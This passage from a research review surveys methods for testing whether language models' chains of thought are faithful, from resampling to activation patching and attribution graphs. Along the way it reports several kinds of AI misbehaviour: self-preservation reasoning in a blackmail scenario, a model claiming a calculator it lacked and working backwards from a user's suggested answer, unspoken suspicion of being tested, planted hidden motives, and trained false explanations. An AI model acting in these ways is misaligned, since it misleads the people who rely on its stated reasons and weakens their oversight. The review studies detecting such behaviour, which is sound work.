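Resampling avoids foreign text by having the model write every replacement itself. Macar and colleagues keep the chain up to just before a sentence S, let the model continue from there 100 times, and look at the continuations in which the next sentence means something different. They then compare the outcomes with those the model reaches when S stays in place:

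importance(S) = D( outcomes when S is replaced ‖ outcomes when S is kept )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The higher the value, the more including the sentence changed what the model was likely to do.

Models often restate a removed idea a few lines later, which would make an important sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the chain, and count how many attempts this takes. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them changed almost nothing, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more, although someone reading the chain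 would probably have picked self-preservation as the motive.

The researchers also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Chains almost never mention race or gender, but the names affected which other reasons the model wrote, and some of those, such as calling the candidate overqualified, strongly favoured rejection. When the researchers compared Black women with White men, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. "Overqualified" may therefore have influenced the decision and also be a reason the model gives more readily for people with certain names.

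The method's main drawback is the computation it requires. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence for a 50-sentence chain takes 5,000 runs. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to analyzing decisions afterward than to monitoring them as they happen.

### Do the important steps look important?

Having someone read the chain and pick out the steps that mattered would take much less effort than editing it, and on one benchmark reading even seems to work better. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label over 1,000 chains as faithful or unfaithful, then tested eleven detection methods against the labels. Language models that read and judged the chain generally did best, scoring up to 79 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding unfaithful chains with avoiding false alarms. Editing the chain by adding mistakes scored 67 on one model's algebra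 problems but only 15 on another model's biology questions, where random guessing scored 37.5.

But the experts could not see how the models had reached their answers either, and they labelled the chains by visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Judges that read text naturally match these labels well, because the labels also came from reading text.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a study from September 2026, compared judges with a measurement of what each step did. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

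advantage = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before the step)

They estimated each probability by having the model complete the chain 50 times from that point. A step counted as consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it had changed the probability by more than 0.1. In one geometry solution, the model twice stopped to check for errors, using nearly the same words each time. The first check had no effect, but the second led it to find a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

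The main experiment used 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with ten responses to each from three small Qwen3 models. Du and colleagues also tested the smallest model with its longer "thinking" mode switched on. Very few steps were consequential, about 2 per cent for the smallest model without thinking mode. Many chains on easy problems contained none.

Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of each step from the text. They scored each model's ratings from 0 to 1 by how well the ratings ranked the consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not reach 1, because the measured importance is an estimate from 50 runs. The researchers compared one half of the runs with the other and put the realistic maximum at roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The best of the four models scored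 about a ninth of that maximum on problems like those used for training and about a sixth on a separate benchmark.

Training models specifically for the task helped, but mainly on responses with wrong answers:

| Trained models, on problems like those in training | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Realistic maximum | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
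| Share of the top 0.5 per cent of picks that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |

Results may have been better on wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those responses was often the statement of the final answer. A trained model could score well by picking that line. When the answer was correct, the text gave little indication of which steps had led to it. A doctor who agrees with a model's diagnosis and wants to know which finding decided it is in a similar position, although nobody has repeated the experiment on medical reasoning or with human readers.

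A step can be necessary and still have low advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that solves a logic problem correctly from any point in its chain. Each step may be essential, but writing it changes no probabilities because the model would have written it anyway. In the loan case, a model that always identifies a high debt ratio and always refuses would show no advantage for the sentence about debt, even though the debt caused the refusal.

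Du and colleagues also found that in 61 per cent of the smallest model's responses with thinking mode on, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every point, compared with 24 per cent with it off. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began, but it may have needed the reasoning to reach the answer, because each continuation from the first step still included a full chain of thought.

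They also applied the measure to a hint test in which the smallest model judged 100 moral disputes. When the model was given no hint, 58 per cent of its chains contained a consequential step, compared with only 15 per cent when it was given one, including chains that mentioned the hint. This fits Barez and colleagues' warning that a chain can mention a hint while its other steps have no effect.

### Predicting the answers to altered cases

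Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation (predicting the answer from the input and the explanation) from counterfactual simulation (predicting the answer to an altered input after seeing the original case). If a high debt ratio is the stated reason the bank's model refused an applicant, a reader should expect the model to be more likely to approve the same applicant with less debt.

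Mayne and colleagues measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as readers and predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

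If readers are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, the score is one third. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions less accurate. All 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction.

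The models' randomness doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score a reader would get by always predicting the most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this upper limit was 77.8 per cent, while the actual score was 35.6 per cent.

An explanation can score well because it is plausible, even if it has little to do with how the model decided. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell only slightly, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family. They see the drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but about nine-tenths of the benefit remained with the unrelated model's explanations.

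Readers also bring their own knowledge, so it is difficult to ensure that they base their predictions on the explanation, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out. Comparing their accuracy with and without the explanation helps, but the result then depends on the reader. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations improved both people's and language models' predictions on yes-or-no questions. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker model acting as reader and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. The gain also varied with how the questions were altered. Chains of thought helped no more than explanations the model wrote after answering.

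The benefit may disappear on less structured tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that two Qwen models' explanations did not help any of five readers. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations became specific, confident and often wrong. Hase and Potts had more success with training, but mainly with planted clues. Their method improved detection of a clue's influence by 35 points, but training models on more general altered questions improved prediction by only 2 points.

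A loan form is closer to the structured records on which explanations did help. Even so, the bank would need test cases with altered postcodes. A reader told only about debt and employment would predict that a new postcode makes no difference, and the bank would miss the mistake if it varied only those two factors.

### Training a verifier

Because causal tests are slow, Barez and colleagues propose using them to train a verifier, a second model that flags suspect chains of thought. For each prompt, researchers would collect one chain that the model used to reach its answer and one that looks plausible but contains steps that played no causal role. The verifier would learn to tell them apart, and researchers would measure its accuracy on new prompts. A hospital could then screen every explanation with the verifier and run causal tests only on those it flagged.

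The training pairs are the weak point. If researchers construct the non-causal chains artificially, the verifier may learn to recognise artificial text. If they label chains by editing or resampling, the verifier will inherit the errors of those methods. Barez and colleagues themselves leave open whether verifiers would learn meaningful patterns. Du and colleagues' trained models had a similar task and mostly failed on correct answers, which is not encouraging.

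Verifiers may also work poorly in conditions they were not trained on. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of faithfulness detector on nearly 15,000 chains. Every existing detector performed substantially worse when the subject, model or language changed. But over 80 per cent of the inconsistency in the verdicts came from random variation between runs. A hospital would therefore need to validate a verifier on its own model and kind of case, and run it more than once.

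Mohammad and colleagues also prove a limit on behavioural tests in general. If two models respond identically to every change a tester makes, but only one actually uses its written reasoning, no detector that relies on those responses alone can tell which one does.

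## How can stated reasoning be checked against the model's internals?

Internal methods can sometimes distinguish models that respond identically to every behavioural test. Suppose the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The model refuses an applicant, citing debt and short employment, and the bank wants to know whether the postcode also influenced the refusal. Some internal methods estimate how much the postcode mattered, and some find which parts of the network carried its influence. Others show only that the model encoded the postcode, which is much less informative because the postcode was on the form.

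### Gradients and relevance

The cheapest check uses gradients. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers before the first layer, and software can calculate how much the output would change if any of those numbers changed slightly. Let the refusal score be the log-probability of "refuse" minus the log-probability of "approve". A common attribution for a token multiplies each of its numbers by the matching gradient and adds up the results:

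attribution(token) = sum over i of xᵢ × ∂score/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network gives an attribution for every token on the form. If the postcode has a large attribution but the chain of thought never mentions the postcode, the bank has a reason to look further.

A gradient describes only tiny changes, however. In a simplified model that takes the debt ratio as a single number, suppose the refusal score rises steadily by 1 as the ratio goes from 25 to 45 per cent and then levels off. For an applicant at 60 per cent the gradient is zero, so the debt ratio gets an attribution of zero even if it was the whole reason for the refusal. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline x₀ to the actual input x:

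integrated gradient = (x − x₀) × average of ∂score/∂x between x₀ and x

With a baseline of 25 per cent, the average gradient over the 35 points is 1/35, and multiplying by 35 gives the full rise of 1. With a baseline of 45 per cent, the result is zero again. The result therefore depends on the baseline, and it isn't obvious what a neutral postcode would be.

Gradients also become noisy in large networks. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, build on an alternative called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each component's share among its inputs roughly in proportion to what they contributed:

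relevance(i) = activation(i) × propagation coefficient(i)

The rules for calculating the coefficients aim to keep total relevance the same at every layer. They do this partly by treating some quantities that can change as fixed, including the attention pattern, which determines how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position. If the postcode led the model to draw more on the eight months in a job, this method could credit the employment record and miss the postcode's influence.

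### Activation patching

All these attributions predict what a change would do, while activation patching makes the change. To use this method, the bank needs two forms that differ only in the postcode and lead to different decisions.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the real form and refuses the loan, and the bank saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the form with the other postcode and approves the loan.
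3. The bank repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the activation of one component with the value it saved from the clean run.
4. It measures how far the output moves back towards refusal.

The component might be an attention head, which moves information between positions, or an MLP block, which processes information at one position. If a is the component's activation in the corrupted run, δ is the difference between the two runs and M is the refusal score, then:

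effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

share recovered = (M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted)

For example, if the score is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1.4 after the swap, the component recovers 2.4 of the 3 points, or 80 per cent. The component must therefore carry information about the postcode that pushes the model towards refusal. This is direct evidence against a chain of thought that gives only debt and employment as reasons. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls activation patching the gold standard for this kind of causal question.

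Changing the postcode on the form would show that it altered the decision, and patching can also show how. The bank can swap activations at the postcode itself, or at the words about employment in the chain, to learn whether the postcode affected the decision through the written reasoning or bypassed it. Barez and colleagues propose testing chains in this way, by finding the activations tied to each written step and removing them to see whether later steps and the answer change. They call a chain that passes "causal". This is a weaker standard than faithful, because the steps contributed to the answer but the chain may leave out other factors that also did.

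A patched run combines parts of two runs, so the model may end up in a state it would never reach on its own, as can also happen when a researcher inserts a sentence the model didn't write into its chain of thought. The result also depends on the second form, so other components might have stood out if the bank had chosen a different comparison postcode.

Patching one component at a time can wrongly suggest that the activations from a chain of thought have no influence on the answer, when that influence is spread across many components. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solve arithmetic word problems with and without a chain of thought. They took the output of each attention head at each word of the chain and inserted it into the run without a chain, just before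 the model answered. No single head moved the model's output much. When they inserted the outputs of a selected group of heads together, the model's output moved towards what it produced with a chain. Head outputs from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random ones did not produce it.

Dura and colleagues also point out that patching shows that a component carries enough information to shift the answer, but not that the model depends on that component. To test whether the model depends on the selected heads, they set the heads' outputs to zero, and the model got fewer answers right.

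### Faster estimates of a patch

Patching every component means at least one extra run for each, which soon becomes impractical in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

estimated effect = gradient of M × δ

This assumes that the output responds linearly to the swap. When it doesn't, the estimate can be worthless. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimated with actual effects on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to work out who receives something, as in "Then Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the estimates had almost no correlation (0.006) with the actual effects.

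Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' own method, relevance patching, keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with the propagation coefficient. This raised the correlation to 0.956 with about the same amount of computation. But the gains for attention heads were smaller, and someone has to choose suitable rules for each model design. They also tested it on tasks where the answer depends on a single next word, and leave free-form text, such as a chain of thought, to future work.

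Zhang and Wang asked instead when the plain gradient estimate fails. They write the true effect as the estimate plus two corrections:

true effect = gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Earlier corrections were based on the assumption that the error came from the patched component, for instance from the curvature of a neuron's own response. Zhang and Wang found that most of it comes from how later parts of the network respond. The two kinds of curvature differed by a factor of between 2 and 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting an estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors of over 750 per cent, which was worse than leaving the estimate uncorrected.

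They turn the middle term into a warning:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimated effect|)

If the estimate for a component is +0.2 and the middle term is −0.3, the reliability score is 1.5 and the true effect is close to −0.1, so the estimate has the wrong sign. Despite its name, a high reliability score means the estimate is unreliable. On the model Pythia-410M, flagging every component that scored above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. This threshold flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of those had errors that large, but a false alarm requires only some extra computation.

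Adding the middle term to the estimate takes one more backward pass, and how much it helps depends on the task. For the five components that mattered most in Llama-3.1-8B, making the correction in five small steps cut the average error from about 20 to 4 per cent on the sentences about who receives something, but only from 53 to 49 per cent on recalling facts. The researchers swapped single words or names and tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, so a bank could not assume that the correction would work well on its long forms.

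These errors affect which components an investigator looks at. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the naming task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. An investigator who used the estimates to choose the top 20 heads for proper patching would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. In the usual linear form, it multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight and adds the results:

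probability of the property = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The bank might collect the model's activations on 2,000 forms, label each form by whether its postcode belongs to a poor district, fit w and b, and test the probe on forms it hasn't seen. An accuracy of 95 per cent would mean that a simple calculation on the activations can usually predict whether the district is poor.

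If a probe can detect a poor postcode in the model's activations, that doesn't show that the model used this information to decide. The model read the postcode, so its activations almost certainly contain some trace of it, just as they may contain a trace of the application's reference number. Barez and colleagues accordingly class probing among the efficient methods that give only a coarse or correlational picture. A successful probe therefore doesn't contradict a chain of thought that leaves the postcode out. The probe may also have learned to recognise low rents instead of poor postcodes. Failure to detect the postcode is weak evidence too, because the information may be at another layer or in a form that a linear calculation can't recover.

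The same caution applies to probes that predict the model's answer. If a probe at the first word of the chain correctly predicts the refusal, the model may already have settled on it, or the probe may just have learned that applicants with high debts usually get refused.

Researchers can follow a probe with an intervention. They remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and let the model continue:

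h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

If the model now approves the loan, it was using information encoded along that direction, but the direction may also encode the rent or the employer's address.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have to choose a property before they can train a probe to detect it. Sparse autoencoders produce a long list of candidate concepts without researchers specifying them in advance. Researchers use them because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

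The autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

reconstruction ĥ = W₂f + b₂

training loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of all features)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss rewards the network for recovering the original activation, and the second penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all features are zero on any given text. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active and give it a label such as "poor neighbourhood". If that feature is active when the bank's model refuses, the bank can set the feature to zero and see whether the decision changes.

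Features can describe a model's behavior much more compactly than neurons can. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied how the tiny model Pythia-70M matches verbs to subjects and found that about 100 features accounted for most of its performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

But a feature's label is a person's summary of some examples, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that such summaries are usually too coarse. Features can also be narrower than the concept a checker has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A specific feature can also replace a general one in some cases, so that the general feature covers something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". A bank that switched off its model's "poor neighbourhood" feature could therefore miss a notorious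 district that has its own feature.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. In the experiment on verbs, the features failed to capture part of the main stream of activations between layers. Removing that part severely damaged the model's performance, so it was important to the task.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs try to show how features combine to produce an answer. Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the MLP blocks compute and does so with features people can label. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. They substitute it for the model's own MLP blocks and calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one:

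edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The input to a feature is the sum of the edges that lead to it. In the loan case, a graph might contain an edge from "poor neighbourhood" to "credit risk" and another from "credit risk" to "refuse". The full graph can have millions of edges, so software removes the weak parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

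The graph describes the substitute, an imperfect copy of the original model. For an 18-layer research model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. To make the two agree on a particular prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features miss, and they copy the attention patterns from the original. Identical outputs don't guarantee identical mechanisms, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing features in the original. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated with its measured influence at 0.72.

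Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to tell different kinds of chain apart in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the graph contained the square root of 64, as the chain stated. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In a third prompt, the user claimed to have got 4 by working the problem out by hand. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4 and for division by 5 made it less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's chain led to those instead.

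That is a very clear demonstration of an unfaithful chain of thought, but the researchers chose the examples and already had a good idea of what they would find. They report that graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graph of the cosine problem also doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method takes attention patterns as given.

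This gap matters for checking chains of thought because hint tests mostly use multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following "B" but left out the step where the model recognised 1945 as correct. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. If the postcode led to a refusal by suppressing a feature that would otherwise have made leniency more likely, the graph would not show it.

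### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They asked for the answer in one word, and the model correctly gave 95. It explained its method as adding digit by digit and carrying.

The graph contained two main parallel routes. One worked out the last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 fed a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which led to "the sum ends in 5". The other estimated the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to "the sum is near 92". Together the routes produced 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

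Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features in the model. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route largely shut down, the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the graph predicted. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits, because one explanation of the 8, that it comes from 9 + 9, fails in another test. The same logic predicts 92 when the feature for 9 is suppressed, but the model answered 91.

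The model's stated method was to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer within the conversation that contained this explanation and found the same set of features, so the longer conversation had not caused the model to use a different method.

The model's account is partly right, since it did combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. But the graph shows no carrying, because the tens digit came from a rough estimate of the total. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

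The model also gave its explanation after the fact, having answered in one word with no chain of thought. If it had first written out the ones, the carried 1 and the tens, it might well have used them to reach 95, and the same description could then have been faithful. The case shows how little a model may know about a computation it didn't write down, but it is weaker evidence about chains of thought that contain the working.

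### Backup pathways

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes to the answer on almost every prompt they examined. For instance, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. This complicates any test that removes one cause and checks whether the answer changes.

Suppose the bank's model starts with a refusal score of −1 and refuses the loan if the score is above zero. The debt adds 2 and the postcode adds 2, for a total of 3. If the bank removes either the postcode's route or the debt's route, the score falls to 1 and the model still refuses. Testing one route at a time therefore makes it seem that neither mattered, but removing both returns the score to −1 and the model approves the loan.

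Barez and colleagues describe a "Hydra Effect", in which a second route takes over when a researcher blocks the first. The second route may contribute nothing in the normal run. So even if the postcode's route caused the refusal, the score might hardly move when the bank blocks that route. An unchanged answer is therefore as hard to interpret here as it is when a researcher deletes a written step.

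Several checks can partly remedy this. The bank can watch the refusal score instead of the decision, which would have shown the fall from 3 to 1. It can check whether other components become more active after the removal. It can also add a route instead of removing one, by inserting the postcode's activations into a run that would have ended in approval. Removing routes in combination is the most thorough test, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads.

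### Turning activations into text

The methods so far produce scores, labels and diagrams that need an expert to interpret them. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, produce ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the procedure. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. A common measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

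FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A value of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time.

The descriptions have helped to find things that a model didn't write. In a safety test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, 16 per cent of the time they contained signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this. In another exercise, an auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoder, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools.

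A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score tests whether the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false sentence can do that, just as "the man with the martini" can identify a guest who is drinking water. They see the same problem with chains of thought, because in both cases people treat text that a model has learned to produce alongside a process as a report on that process.

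Experiments suggest that a written description of a model's activation can help reconstruct that activation without being accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early work by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on a description's wording even though the description is false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, in a repeat of the training on three open models, invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

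One test changed how the training begins. Before the verbalizer and reconstructor learn from each other, they learn from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a passage. Researchers working with Qwen2.5-7B trained one autoencoder on ordinary guesses and another on guesses they had asked Claude to make false. One false guess about a passage on Latin American textile art placed the art's origins in Portuguese fishing villages. After the full training, the second autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the first, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were untrue of the passage.

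The false guesses usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly. This may explain much of the result, because earlier work had found that reconstruction depends mostly on the part of a description about the last token. Training also removed some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers ended every guess with a demand to destroy Carthage, the demand disappeared from the descriptions early in the final stage of training.

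The autoencoder trained on ordinary guesses also did badly, with 92.4 per cent of its statements implausible. Both were small-scale versions for an older model. Anthropic's own autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. Its claims about the text's general theme were true 64 per cent of the time, and its claims about details 24 per cent. Its FVE was nevertheless lower, at 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder's claims are true.

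All these figures measure whether a description fits the passage, which anyone can check. It is harder to establish whether the description fits the model's computation, because there is no independent record to compare it with. If a description of the bank's refusal mentioned a deprived area, the verbalizer might have found this in the activation or guessed it from other traces of the form. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm what it finds by other methods. The bank should therefore treat a mention of a deprived area as a reason to run a patching experiment on the postcode.

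### Cost and access

When Dura and colleagues patched a chain of thought, testing all the attention heads at a single token position took 29.58 seconds on one professional graphics card. They used a model with half a billion parameters and tested the heads one at a time. The time grows in proportion to the length of the chain, so a chain of 500 tokens would take about four hours, and a chain of 5,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, would take about 41 hours. For larger models, Zhang and Wang put their one-step correction at between 2.4 and 28.7 hours per task on one graphics card, and integrated gradients at about 25 days.

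Natural language autoencoders generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe. At 200 tokens per description, describing one activation for each token in a 500-token chain of thought would take 100,000 tokens. Attribution graphs require human analysis as well as computation. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained analyst can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, but needs more time to test it.

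The methods also differ in what a checker needs before starting:

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and relevance | Read activations, run backward passes | A baseline or a set of rules, depending on the method |
| Activation patching | Read and overwrite activations | Matched pairs of inputs |
| Attribution and relevance patching | Read activations, run backward passes | Matched pairs of inputs |
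| Probes | Read activations | Labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Read activations, and overwrite them to test a feature | An autoencoder trained for that model |
| Attribution graphs | Read and overwrite activations, run backward passes | A transcoder trained for that model |
| Natural language autoencoders | Read activations | Two more copies of the model, trained for the purpose |

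All of these methods require either open weights or the developer's cooperation, because commercial services return text but not activations. A bank that runs an open-weight model can use gradients, patching and probes immediately. For some open models it can also download a natural language autoencoder, since Anthropic has released several along with the training code. A bank that uses Claude or GPT through an online service cannot run these checks itself. It could study an open model instead, but the results would describe that model and not the one used to refuse the applicant. To check the model it used, the bank has to ask the developer to run the check and accept the developer's report, unless its contract lets an outside auditor examine the activations.

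## How much do internal methods add to what the model says?

Internal methods take computation, skilled staff and often the developer's help. Before using them, a bank should know what they would reveal beyond the model's explanations and its past decisions. Many studies can't show this. In these studies, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model, give an investigator a tool that reads activations, and count how often the investigator finds the behaviour. If a few good questions would have exposed it anyway, the investigator's success is poor evidence for the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To remove it, they trained 720 small models, choosing each model's decision rule and how truthful its explanations would be.

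### Models with known rules

Zhong and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to answer yes or no by applying a rule to ten named fields. The question was whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request broke a policy. For a car, the fields included brand, condition, horsepower and price. Each rule was a decision tree, a short series of questions such as "Is the car used?" that ends in yes or no. It used only one to four of the fields. The researchers trained on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only models that followed it in over 95 per cent of new cases.

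A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to state the true reason after the answer, for example "yes, because the condition is used". The rest learned to state, with equal confidence, a false reason taken from a second rule that shared no fields with the real one.

GPT-5.1 then saw ten randomly chosen inputs with a model's answers and tried to work out the rule. It received at most one further kind of information, either the model's explanations or the output of one internal method on the same ten inputs. GPT-4.1 applied the proposed rule to 90 other inputs, and the score was the percentage on which it matched the model's answer:

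| Given besides the ten examples | Models that don't explain | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
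| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The logit lens turns the activations at a middle layer into next-word predictions, as if that layer were the last. Circuit tracing produces attribution graphs. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way.

When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were false, GPT-5.1 scored 1.9 points lower with them than with the examples alone, a drop that could be chance. But the false explanations did mislead GPT-5.1, whose proposed rules named irrelevant fields from them 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent expected by chance. Relevance patching scored about 79 in all three groups. Autoencoder features, the logit lens and circuit tracing scored within about two points of the examples alone.

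An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model explains itself truthfully. If a share p of models do and the rest explain themselves falsely, the expected scores are:

reading the explanations: 81.8p + 73.1(1 − p)

relevance patching: 79.4p + 78.7(1 − p)

Choosing relevance patching loses 2.4 points if the explanations are true and gains 5.6 if they are false, so the two choices have equal expected scores at p = 0.7. On these figures, an auditor who trusts the explanations of fewer than about seven models in ten should prefer relevance patching. The threshold is rough, given the confidence intervals, but the possible gain is clearly larger than the possible loss.

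Relevance patching helped more with identifying the right fields than with predicting decisions. For models that gave no explanation, it raised a score for naming the relevant fields and no others from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Accuracy in predicting decisions rose by only 4.7 points, because it also requires knowing the right thresholds, such as the price above which the model's answer is no. With four-field rules, accuracy was only 60.8 per cent even with relevance patching. A refused applicant may care more about which fields counted than about predicting other people's results, so the accuracy figures probably understate the method's value to them.

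### Why gradients helped and features didn't

A probe can detect a postcode in a model's activations whether or not the postcode affects the decision. Zhong and colleagues found the same problem in most of the methods they tested. Using 80 car-buying models, they took the importance score that each method gave to each two-valued field, such as brand or condition. They then calculated how much of the variation in those scores came from which field it was, from the field's value, and from whether the model's rule used it:

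| Method | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule used it |
|---|---|---|---|
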